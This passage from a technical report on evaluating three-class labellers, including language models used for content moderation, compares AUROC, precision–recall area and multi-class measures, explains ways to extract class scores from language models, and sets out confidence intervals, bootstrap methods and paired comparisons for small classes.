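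The opposing case comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Let $t$ be the score of a random positive item, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the false-positive rate with the cut-off at $t$, and $q(t)$ the share of all items that score above $t$. They show that

$$\text{AUC}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big],\qquad \text{precision–recall area}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

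Apart from the factor $1-\pi$, which is the same for every model on a given test set, the only difference is the division by $q(t)$. Because $q(t)$ is small near the top of the ranking, dividing by it gives mistakes there much more weight.

For example, a model might rank eight messages with the only two unsafe ones in second and eighth place. An improved model could swap either unsafe message with the harmless one directly above it.

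| Ranking | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original (2nd and 8th) | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| Top pair swapped (1st and 8th) | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Bottom pair swapped (2nd and 7th) | 0.500 | 0.393 |

Both corrections raise the AUC by 0.083, but average precision rises by 0.250 for the correction at the top and by 0.018 for the one at the bottom. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. The precision–recall area suits a company that can test only a few candidate drugs, because the top of the list matters most. In early cancer screening, where a missed case is the worst outcome, the lowest-scoring positives matter most, but the precision–recall area gives them the least weight.

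They also argue that using precision–recall area can be unfair. If positives are much rarer in one group of people than in another, the corrections that raise the area most tend to be in the group where positives are common. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly picked the best of 15 random changes to a ranking. Picking by precision–recall area improved the ranking in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group, while picking by AUC improved both. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the predicted bias was clearer where they differed more. A moderation team could have the same problem if unsafe messages were much rarer in one language than in another.

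McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the precision–recall area is better than the ROC area for imbalanced classes. Of these, 167 cite no source for this, and another 135 cite only works that do not make the claim. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) makes a milder version of the claim, warning that ROC AUC can be deceptive under severe imbalance and calling the precision–recall curve "often more informative".

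In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue, in reply to Saito and Rehmsmeier, that imbalance does not inflate the AUC, because a given classifier's AUC stays the same whatever the class mix. The ROC curve also does not hide precision, since anyone can calculate it from a point on the curve and the prevalence. For users who care about the top of the ranking, they suggest using the area under only the first part of the ROC curve, for example up to a false-positive rate of 0.1. In their simulations, this partial area distinguishes classifiers that do well at the top from those that do not, and it does not change with the class mix.

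They also show that dividing the precision–recall area by its baseline does not make it comparable between datasets. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports this ratio as an "enrichment ratio", alongside both areas. The problem is easy to see in a test by Baygin and colleagues, who took one set of scores and repeated each negative 99 times:

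| Prevalence | ROC AUC | Average precision | Average precision ÷ prevalence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.866 | 0.884 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.866 | 0.354 | 35.4 |

The classifier is the same in both rows, but the ratio in the last column is 20 times higher in the second.

The two sides agree on the mathematics and mostly disagree about how the metric should be used. McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the precision–recall area for choosing between models. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a user can infer very little from an AUC of 0.886 about how many alerts will be false. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on finding a rare heart condition, uses average precision to select models because screening acts on the highest-ranked patients. This is a good reason when doctors can follow up only a few patients, but a poor one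 when the aim is to miss nobody. The paper also reports the AUC because average precision is not comparable between datasets with different prevalences.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out that neither area gives the number of false alarms at the cut-off a team will use. Once the moderation team has chosen a cut-off, precision and recall measured there, on messages with the team's own class mix, are more useful than either area.

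### One measure for all classes at once

The volume under the ROC surface treats all three classes together, whereas M and the one-versus-rest mean break the problem into two-class problems. With three classes, each decision rule has three recalls, and the best combinations that the scores allow form a surface inside a cube. The volume under this surface is the chance that the labeller correctly sorts three items, one drawn at random from each class. When the classes are ordered and the labeller gives a single score, this volume is Waegeman and colleagues' main measure, described in the previous section.

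As with that measure, random scores give 1/6, not 0.5. A labeller that separates safe messages perfectly but orders borderline and unsafe ones at random has an M of 0.833 but a volume of 0.5, because it gets the whole order right half the time. A single weak pair therefore lowers the volume more than it lowers M. Like M, the volume does not depend on class sizes.

Its main drawbacks arise with more than three classes. Giudici and colleagues object that nobody can then picture the surface. Yang and colleagues note that computing time grows roughly as the number of items raised to half the number of classes (rounded down). This is the fifth power for ten classes, but with three classes the computation takes little more time than sorting the scores.

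Giudici and colleagues propose a single ROC curve instead. They calculate recall and the false-positive rate for each class against the rest at a series of cut-offs, then take a weighted average of each rate across the classes. The weights come from a multidimensional version of the Gini index, a measure of inequality, and depend on the mean and spread of the model's predicted probabilities for each class.

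They tried the method on credit ratings of 1,803 companies in nine classes:

| Model | New measure | Mean one-versus-rest AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision tree | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Bagging classifier | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The decision tree ranks first under the new measure but joint last under the ordinary mean. Giudici and colleagues regard the lower and more widely spread scores as a sign of prudence. But the weights come from each model's own predictions, so the four models are not scored on the same scale, and a model's score can change because its weights changed.

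The chance level is also unclear. The paper gives 1/9 as the random baseline for nine classes. But its formula sets the area to $(G+1)/2$, where $G$ is an index between 0 and 1, so the area should never be below 0.5. The bagging classifier nevertheless gets 0.44. The measure is not a safe basis for choosing between labellers until the baseline is settled and the weights are the same for every model.

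## Where a language model's class scores come from

A language model returns text, so an evaluator who wants a three-class AUC has to get the class scores some other way. Three sources are common, and some evaluators use the hard labels as a fourth.

| Source of the scores | Access needed | Distinct values per class |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the label tokens | The model's weights, or a service that returns token probabilities | Nearly one per message |
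| Confidence stated in the answer | Text only | Often a dozen or fewer |
| Share of repeated samples | Text only, with several runs per message | One more than the number of samples |
| Hard labels | Text only, one run | Two: 1 for the predicted class, 0 for the others |

### Probabilities of the label tokens

Before a language model writes each token (a word or word fragment), it calculates a probability for every token it could write. The simplest way to get class scores is to name the classes A, B and C in the prompt, read the probabilities of those three letters where the answer should begin, and divide each by their sum. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without training examples, uses this method, which takes one run of the model per text. If a label has several spellings, such as "safe" and "Safe", Proboszcz and Cichosz add up the probabilities of the spellings.

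A label written out in full may consist of several tokens. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) adds the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and then rescales over the labels:

$$L_j=\sum_t \log P(\text{token } t \text{ of label } j \mid \text{prompt, earlier tokens}),\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{L_j}}{\sum_k e^{L_k}}$$

Suppose "safe" is one token with probability 0.30, "borderline" is two tokens with probabilities 0.15 and 0.80, and "unsafe" is two tokens with probabilities 0.20 and 0.90. Multiplying each label's token probabilities gives 0.30, 0.12 and 0.18, which add up to 0.60. Dividing each product by 0.60 gives rescaled scores of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The remaining 0.40 is the probability of replies that begin with something other than these labels, such as "The".

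Reading only the first token is quicker, but it can't separate labels that start with the same word, such as "clear reply" and "clear non-reply" in the SemEval task on politicians' answers. The first token may also begin words that are not labels. For example, the Llama models in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) split "SUPPORTS" into "S", "UPPORT" and "S". In rare cases, their most likely first token belonged to a different label from their most likely full label. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) arranges the labels' tokens in a tree and runs the model along its branches to get a probability for each complete label.

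Multiplication also penalizes long labels, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the example, this gives 0.30 for "safe", 0.35 for "borderline" and 0.42 for "unsafe", so the predicted label changes from "safe" to "unsafe". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) show in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* that the geometric mean is also biased, because it favours labels with predictable endings, such as "Business & Finance", where the last word is almost certain after the first two tokens.

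They therefore also divide each label's score by the score it gets when the input is empty or meaningless, such as "N/A". Compared with plain multiplication, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average macro F1 over eight datasets from 0.542 to 0.635. But it lowered macro F1 on the two datasets with the fewest classes, from 0.838 to 0.780 with four classes and from 0.423 to 0.382 with five, so it may not help with three.

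AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a column, so a fixed bias toward one label in the raw scores can change the hard labels without changing the AUC. But rescaling each message's three scores to add up to 1 can change the order. The message above has a raw "unsafe" score of 0.18 and a total of 0.60, so its rescaled score is 0.30. Another message with a raw score of 0.24 and a total of 0.96 has the higher raw score but a lower rescaled score, 0.25. scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking* requires three-class scores to add up to 1, so users of that library usually have to rescale.

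Asking a model to reason before answering causes a further problem, because its first token is no longer its answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) had already found that first-token probabilities often did not match the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to reason before answering four-option questions, and scored the first character of each reply. Average accuracy was 0.142, versus 0.796 with prompts that did not ask for reasoning. Searching the same replies for the final answer raised the average from 0.142 to 0.755.

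The evaluator can instead read the label's probability after the reasoning, but the reasoning may already have determined the answer, leaving the probability close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

Access to token probabilities varies. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, list OpenAI's service, Claude's and Amazon's Bedrock among those that do not return them. But Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, used token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it is worth checking the particular model. Services that do return probabilities often cover only the most likely tokens. A label missing from the list needs a substitute score, and all messages with that substitute are tied.

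### Confidence stated in words or digits

An evaluator who sees only the text can ask the model for its confidence. One number for the chosen label is not enough for a three-class AUC, because "safe, 80%" does not show how the other 20% divides between borderline and unsafe. Dang and colleagues ask for a probability for each option in multiple-choice questions about images. The probabilities a model states may not add up to 1, so they too may need rescaling.

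Some replies contain no readable number. Dang and colleagues assign these a confidence of 50 out of 100, which hides the failure by placing them in the middle of the ranking. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of cases on one dataset with one prompt wording. With three other wordings, it met their 80% minimum for readable confidences in 12 of 15 combinations of dataset and wording.

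Even when a model's confidence scores are readable numbers, they take few distinct values. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the 872 film-review sentences in the SST-2 test set as positive or negative. The model output only eight distinct confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence values were similarly concentrated. Asking Qwen for a digit from 0 to 9 instead of a percentage produced seven distinct values, mostly 8 and 9.

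With so few values, a user has few cut-offs to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 24% of Qwen's answers left 97.9% of the rest correct. A user who wanted 98% had to use the next available cut-off, which rejected 40% of the answers and left 98.7% of the rest correct.

Merdjanovska and colleagues get finer scores by using the probabilities of the digits. If the model writes "95", they replace each digit with the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one in that position. This produced 630 distinct values on SST-2 and reached 98% accuracy with 28% of answers rejected. The method again needs token probabilities, and it is an approximation because it treats the second digit as independent of the first.

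### Shares of repeated samples

The evaluator can also run the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the output, and use the share of runs that return each label as that class's score. Four runs allow five possible scores per class (0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1), and ten runs allow eleven.

An evaluation with few runs can miss differences in how likely the model is to choose a rare class. Suppose a model answers "unsafe" with a probability of 0.10 for every unsafe message and 0.01 for every other message. These probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, so their AUC is 1.0. But in four runs, about two-thirds of the unsafe messages and 96% of the others never get the label "unsafe". Most pairs of an unsafe message and another message therefore tie with a score of zero, and the expected AUC is 0.65. With ten runs, it is 0.79.

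Sampling labels can still give a higher AUC than asking the model for a probability. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B predict from hospital discharge notes which patients would die within 30 days. The AUC was 0.660 for stated probabilities and 0.746 for ten repeated label predictions. On a test of whether abstracts supported clinical claims, the figures were 0.903 and 0.938. The repeated runs take more compute, and part of their gain on the discharge notes may come from having more readable results (94%, against 81% of the stated probabilities).

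### AUC from hard labels

Yoon and colleagues report no AUC for a single run that returns only a label. Software will calculate one anyway if the evaluator scores the predicted class as 1 and the other classes as 0.

Take one class as positive, with recall $R$ and specificity $S$. A positive item scores 1 with probability $R$, and a negative item scores 0 with probability $S$. The positive item wins the pair if both happen, which has a probability of $RS$. The two items tie if both score 1 or both score 0. Counting ties as half,

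$$\text{AUC}=RS+\tfrac12\big[R(1-S)+(1-R)S\big]=\frac{R+S}{2}$$

A hard-label AUC is therefore the mean of recall and specificity. Muschelli (2019) gives the same proof in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*.

| Class | Recall, A | Specificity, A | AUC, A | AUC, B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 0.950 | 0.650 | 0.800 | 0.855 |
| Borderline | 0.500 | 0.947 | 0.724 | 0.782 |
| Unsafe | 0.500 | 0.974 | 0.737 | 0.866 |
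| Mean | 0.650 | 0.857 | 0.753 | 0.834 |

Labeller A's mean AUC is 0.753, although its macro recall is only 0.650. The difference comes from specificity, which is easy to keep high for a rare class. For example, a labeller that never assigns "unsafe" has a specificity of 1 for that class. Chance level is also higher for mean AUC (0.5) than for macro recall (0.333).

A's mean AUC also depends on the class mix, and falls to 0.738 when the classes are equal in size. Hand and Till's M does not depend on the mix, but for hard labels with three classes it equals (1 + 3 × macro recall)/4. It therefore gives no information beyond macro recall, though its value is higher whenever macro recall is below 1.

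An AUC from hard labels is not comparable to one from graded scores. Hard labels give a single point on the ROC curve, which the software joins to the two corners with straight lines. Graded scores give many points, and their curve usually lies above those lines. For example, bell-curve scores with an AUC of 0.80 allow an accuracy of about 0.72 at the best cut-off when the two classes are equal in size. If the developer keeps only the labels from that cut-off, the AUC also falls to about 0.72, even though the model and its decisions at that cut-off are the same.

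The gap between A's 0.753 and labeller C's 0.883 therefore doesn't show that C would make better decisions. Hard labels can also raise the AUC. In the earlier example, an unsafe message and a borderline one both got the right label, but the borderline one had the higher "unsafe" score. Replacing the scores with labels would put that pair in the right order.

Muschelli objects to the straight lines because a user with only one cut-off cannot choose the points along them. The stricter alternative gives no credit for ties, so the AUC becomes $RS$. For A's unsafe class, it would be 0.487 instead of 0.737. In Muschelli's example, two commands in the statistics package Stata report 0.604 and 0.364 for the same data. The stricter rule avoids giving credit for cut-offs that don't exist, but chance no longer has a fixed score, since a constant labeller gets 0 and a coin flip gets 0.25.

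### Sparse scores and the interpolation rule

Merdjanovska and colleagues show how much the treatment of ties can affect a different curve, the accuracy–rejection curve. A user rejects the least confident answers first, and the curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. If many answers have the same confidence, the curve has few points, and the evaluator must decide how to fill the gaps. Linear interpolation joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next available cut-off.

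The results are for Qwen3-32B on four datasets with two to ten classes. The first two columns of results give the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. The AUROC column is an ordinary ROC area, but it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cost is relative to asking for a label alone.

| Source of confidence | Linear | Stepwise | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
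| Share of four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Stated for the two best guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 2.3 |
| Mean stated confidence, four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 6.8 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 1.0 |

Scoring each class by its share of four sampled answers ranks first with linear interpolation and last with stepwise interpolation. Token probabilities score the same under both rules because they have few ties.

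Much of the inflation can come from the end of the curve, where accuracy is 1.0 by convention once the user has rejected every answer. If a model gets 65% of answers right and gives them all the same confidence, its curve has only two points, 0.65 at the start and 1.0 at the end. Linear interpolation gives an area of 0.825, higher than any method in the table, although the confidence is useless. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.65, so Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to prefer it for this curve.

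The same argument does not apply to the ROC curve. scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* passes the curve's points to *auc*, which uses the trapezoidal rule and so joins them with straight lines. Ties then count as half, so a constant score correctly gets 0.5. Merdjanovska and colleagues write that stepwise interpolation is also the default for AUROC, but Muschelli, whom they cite, found that most software interpolates linearly. Their remark is right about average precision, for which scikit-learn does use steps. The mistake about AUROC does not affect the reversal in the table, which concerns only the accuracy–rejection curve.

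### Two quantities called AUROC

The AUCs in the earlier sections measure how well scores rank messages by class. Studies of model confidence often use AUROC, another name for AUC, to mean the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. We use "class AUROC" for the first measure and "correctness AUROC" for the second.

A labeller can do perfectly on the first and no better than chance on the second. In this example, its confidence is the highest of its three scores:

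| Gold label | Score for safe | Score for borderline | Score for unsafe | Label correct? | Confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|:---:|---:|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.90 |
| Safe | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Borderline | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | No | 0.60 |
| Borderline | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.55 |
| Unsafe | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.50 |

In each class's column of scores, every message of that class scores higher than every message of the other classes, so all three class AUROCs are 1.0. The one wrong answer has a confidence of 0.60. Two right answers have higher confidence and two have lower, so the correctness AUROC is 0.5.

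Conversely, a labeller can be poor at the task but have higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose a two-class labeller gives three unsafe messages "unsafe" scores of 0.95, 0.42 and 0.41, and three harmless ones 0.59, 0.58 and 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, it gets only the first and last right. Its confidence is 0.95 in those two answers and below 0.60 in the four wrong ones, so its correctness AUROC is 1.0, but its class AUROC is only 5/9, or about 0.56.

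The distinction helps explain two results that seem to conflict. Repeated sampling scored higher than stated confidence in Yoon and colleagues' study, which measured class AUROC, but lower in Merdjanovska and colleagues' table, which measured correctness AUROC. The models, tasks and numbers of samples also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which source is better in general.

Correctness AUROC also doesn't measure how often a model is right. In *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a version of Llama 3B trained to state its confidence had a correctness AUROC of 0.784 on questions about social situations, compared with 0.545 for the untrained version, but its accuracy was lower (0.653 against 0.685). A team that can check doubtful answers might still prefer the trained version, though the untrained one might be a better choice for labelling without human review.

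### How the scoring protocol changes the result

In Merdjanovska and colleagues' study, turning on Qwen's reasoning changed the ranking of the sources. The correctness AUROC of token probabilities fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to chance. The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.66, and that of the share of four samples rose from 0.573 to 0.622.

Rescaling affects how closely the probabilities match the model's accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared raw and rescaled token probabilities using expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The choice between raw and rescaled probabilities changed this error by 0.149 on average over 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. In the most extreme case, the error fell from 0.891 to 0.066 because the model had placed most of its probability on text other than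 the labels.

An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept the answers, stated confidences and correctness judgements fixed, and changed only the text that preceded each answer when they measured its token probability. The correctness AUROC for these probabilities averaged 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC for stated confidence was 0.702 throughout, so token probabilities did worse than stated confidence after the bare question and better after the original prompt.

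Token probabilities ranked the answers better after the original prompt in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the average does not come from a few unusual cases. In 8 of the 20, the better source of confidence changed, by margins too large to attribute to sampling noise. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. When Kim and Kang added a request for a short answer, with no mention of confidence, token probabilities already did slightly better than stated confidence.

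Kim and Kang measured correctness AUROC on question answering, so the effect on a three-class AUROC may be larger or smaller. But an evaluator who takes labels from one prompt and token probabilities from another is testing two different labellers. Both should come from the prompt that the deployed system will use.

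## Sampling error when one class is small

The figures for labellers A, B and C come from one set of 1,000 messages. Another 1,000 messages from the same source would give different figures, and those for the class with the fewest messages would usually change most. A finds 25 of the 50 unsafe messages, a recall of 0.50, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.63.

### An interval for one recall

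That range is a 95% Wilson interval. If evaluators drew many test sets and calculated such an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. For a recall of $R$ measured on $g$ items, with $z = 1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{R+\dfrac{z^2}{2g}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{R(1-R)}{g}+\dfrac{z^2}{4g^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{g}}$$

Many papers use the simpler $R \pm 1.96\sqrt{R(1-R)/g}$, which assumes that the measured recall follows a bell curve around the true one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this assumption on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller sets. They also have zero width when a model gets everything right. For a system that found all 35 clear non-replies in the SemEval-2026 final evaluation set, the simple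 interval would run from 1 to 1, and Wilson's from 0.90 to 1.

Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the simple formula with fewer than a few hundred items. For a class's recall, only the items in that class count toward this number. The unsafe class has 50 messages, so the advice applies to its recall even though the whole test set has 1,000.

### The standard error of macro recall

The standard error of a figure is its typical distance from the true value. For a class recall it is $\sqrt{R_i(1-R_i)/g_i}$. Different classes contain different messages, so if the messages are independent, the variances (squared standard errors) add up:

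$$\text{SE(macro recall)}=\frac1m\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{R_i(1-R_i)}{g_i}}$$

| Class | Items | Recall, A | Standard error | Share of macro recall's variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 800 | 0.950 | 0.008 | 1% |
| Borderline | 150 | 0.500 | 0.041 | 25% |
| Unsafe | 50 | 0.500 | 0.071 | 74% |

The standard error of A's macro recall is 0.027, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.70. The standard error of A's accuracy is $\sqrt{0.86\times0.14/1{,}000}=0.011$. Macro recall is less certain because it gives each unsafe message sixteen times as much weight as a safe one.

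Adding safe messages hardly reduces the standard error of macro recall, which would still be 0.027 with 8,000 of them instead of 800. Adding 50 unsafe messages would reduce it to 0.022.

### Macro F1

Macro F1 needs a different formula because every mistake affects two classes, so the class F1s are not independent.

Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, solve this with the delta method, which approximates a curved formula by a straight line near the observed counts. If $s_i = g_i + h_i$ is the sum of the row and column totals for class $i$, their result simplifies to

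$$\text{SE(macro F1)}=\frac1m\sqrt{\sum_i n_{ii}\left(\frac{2(1-F_i)}{s_i}\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}n_{ij}\left(\frac{F_i}{s_i}+\frac{F_j}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

Each bracket is roughly how much one more item in that cell would change the sum of the class F1s. For A, another correctly labelled safe message adds 0.0001, while another unsafe message labelled borderline subtracts 0.0071. The standard error is 0.026 for A and 0.022 for B, so B's lead of 0.008 on macro F1 is far too small to be evidence that B is better.

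The approximation is poor when the small classes have very few items. Takahashi and colleagues simulated a three-class task with 80% of items in one class and 10% in each of the others. With 25 items, their 95% intervals contained the true macro F1 79% of the time. This rose to 91% with 100 items, about ten in each small class, and to 94% with 500.

*A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* avoids the approximation for the F1 of a single class by calculating the probability of every possible score. The method assumes that all negative items have the same false-positive rate, which is itself an approximation with three classes because the rate usually differs between safe and borderline messages.

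The precision and recall that Tzouvaras and colleagues report for their SemEval system fit only one confusion matrix. For that matrix, the formula gives the macro F1 of 0.851 a standard error of 0.024. The 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.90 includes the scores of all eight top teams on the leaderboard from Thomas and colleagues (0.81 to 0.89).

### AUC

An AUC is an average over pairs, and the pairs overlap. C's AUC of 0.928 for unsafe messages comes from 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs, but each unsafe message appears in 950 of them. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.001. Hanley and McNeil's formula allows for the overlap. With $\theta$ for the AUC, it is

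$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_+\,n_-}}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil suggest approximating them by $\theta/(2-\theta)$ and $2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$. With these approximations, the standard error of C's AUC is about 0.025, and nearly all of it comes from having only 50 unsafe messages. For unsafe against borderline messages alone, where C's AUC is 0.65, the standard error is 0.047.

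Hand and Till print a version of this formula that sets $\theta$ to the rank sum divided by the number of pairs. That version is wrong, because it gives 9/8 in the earlier six-message example and a probability can't exceed 1. They recommend using the bootstrap to estimate the standard error of their multi-class measure M, because the pairwise AUCs share messages and a formula is hard to derive.

### The bootstrap

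The bootstrap estimates how much a metric would vary between test sets by drawing new sets from the one at hand. It works for any metric in this report:

1. Make one row per item, with its gold label and the labeller's label and scores.
2. Draw as many rows as the test set has, putting each row back after drawing it. Some rows will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the metric on the drawn rows, always averaging over the same three classes.
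4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the 95% interval.

Evaluators can also do step 2 within each class, so that every draw has exactly 800 safe, 150 borderline and 50 unsafe messages. *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's detection from brain scans, resamples this way. Evaluators should resample within classes if they collected a fixed number of messages per class. If they took a random sample of traffic, they should resample from the whole set, because the class counts also vary by chance.

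For A, fixing the class sizes lowers the standard error of accuracy from 0.0110 to 0.0094, but lowers the standard error of macro F1 only from 0.0259 to 0.0256.

When a class has only a few items, some resamples of the whole set will contain none of them. With three items, this happens in about 5% of resamples. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a paper on forecasting clinical assessments, gives an absent class an F1 of zero. This keeps the average over the same classes, but the zeros can extend the interval downwards for a reason unrelated to the model's skill.

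Bootstrapping does not solve the problem of small samples, because it cannot produce a kind of mistake that the test set doesn't contain. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow on small test sets. They recommend a Bayesian method that adds one artificial item to each cell of the two-class confusion matrix and then draws random tables consistent with those counts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar addition before bootstrapping.

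Both methods need care with three classes, because six of the nine cells of the confusion matrix count mistakes. Adding one item to each cell would move the centre of the interval for Tzouvaras and colleagues' system from 0.851 to about 0.826. Adding only a fraction of an item would move it less.

### Related items and repeated runs

The formulas above assume that items are independent, but the 237 question–answer pairs in the SemEval final evaluation set come from only 43 interviews. If a labeller misreads one president's style, it may get several pairs from the same interview wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for such groups. The adjusted standard error was three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

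Adjusting the bootstrap only requires drawing whole interviews instead of single pairs. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that standard errors are too small when there are few groups, and that many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources.

Takahashi and colleagues' own application has this problem. They report a macro F1 of 0.805 for a sleep-stage classifier, with an interval of 0.801 to 0.809, based on about 59,000 half-minute recordings. The recordings come from 62 people, so the interval is probably much too narrow for a claim about new people.

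A language model may also give different labels when rerun on the same messages. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from sampling a particular set of questions. Averaging several runs per item reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

Changing the prompt or the judge model adds further variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small in its safety and ideology applications. A researcher making a claim about the model in general needs to include variation between prompts, though a team that will deploy one fixed prompt can leave it out.

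### Comparing two labellers on the same items

The accuracy intervals for A (0.84 to 0.88) and B (0.80 to 0.84) overlap slightly, but this does not mean that the difference could be chance. Both labellers classified the same messages, and messages that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. An unusually hard test set would lower both scores and leave the difference much the same. The evaluator should therefore calculate the difference item by item. Suppose the results match up as follows:

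| Gold label | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Recall, B minus A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 660 | 100 | 20 | 20 | −0.100 |
| Borderline | 65 | 10 | 35 | 40 | +0.167 |
| Unsafe | 23 | 2 | 17 | 8 | +0.300 |

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the numbers in class $i$ that only A and only B get right, and let $d_i=(b_i-a_i)/g_i$ be the difference in recall. Then

$$\text{SE(difference in macro recall)}=\frac1m\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{1}{g_i}\left(\frac{a_i+b_i}{g_i}-d_i^2\right)}$$

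B's lead in macro recall is 0.122, with a standard error of 0.029 and an interval of 0.06 to 0.18. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 0.036. A's lead in accuracy is 0.040, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.07. Both leads are larger than chance would easily explain, so on a larger test set A would probably still have higher accuracy and B higher macro recall.

For macro F1 or AUC, the evaluator can put both labellers' outputs in the same row of the bootstrap table, calculate both scores on each draw and record the difference. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* does this with 2,000 draws from 539 patients. It keeps each patient's data together and scores every model on the same draws.

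A sign test is a useful check for a rare class. A and B differ on 19 unsafe messages, and B is right on 17 of them. If A and B were equally likely to be right on each of these messages, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

Pairing and repeated runs can make a small test set much more informative. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of it, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of about 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

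Readers of a leaderboard usually don't have the item-by-item results. Wang found that on many evaluations, the standard error of a paired difference in accuracy is close to the standard error of one model's accuracy. If this is also roughly true of macro F1, a gap on the SemEval leaderboard needs to be about 0.05 to be convincing. The winner's lead of 0.04 over the next two systems is slightly too small, and the order from second to eighth place is mostly uncertain.

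### Mistakes in the gold labels

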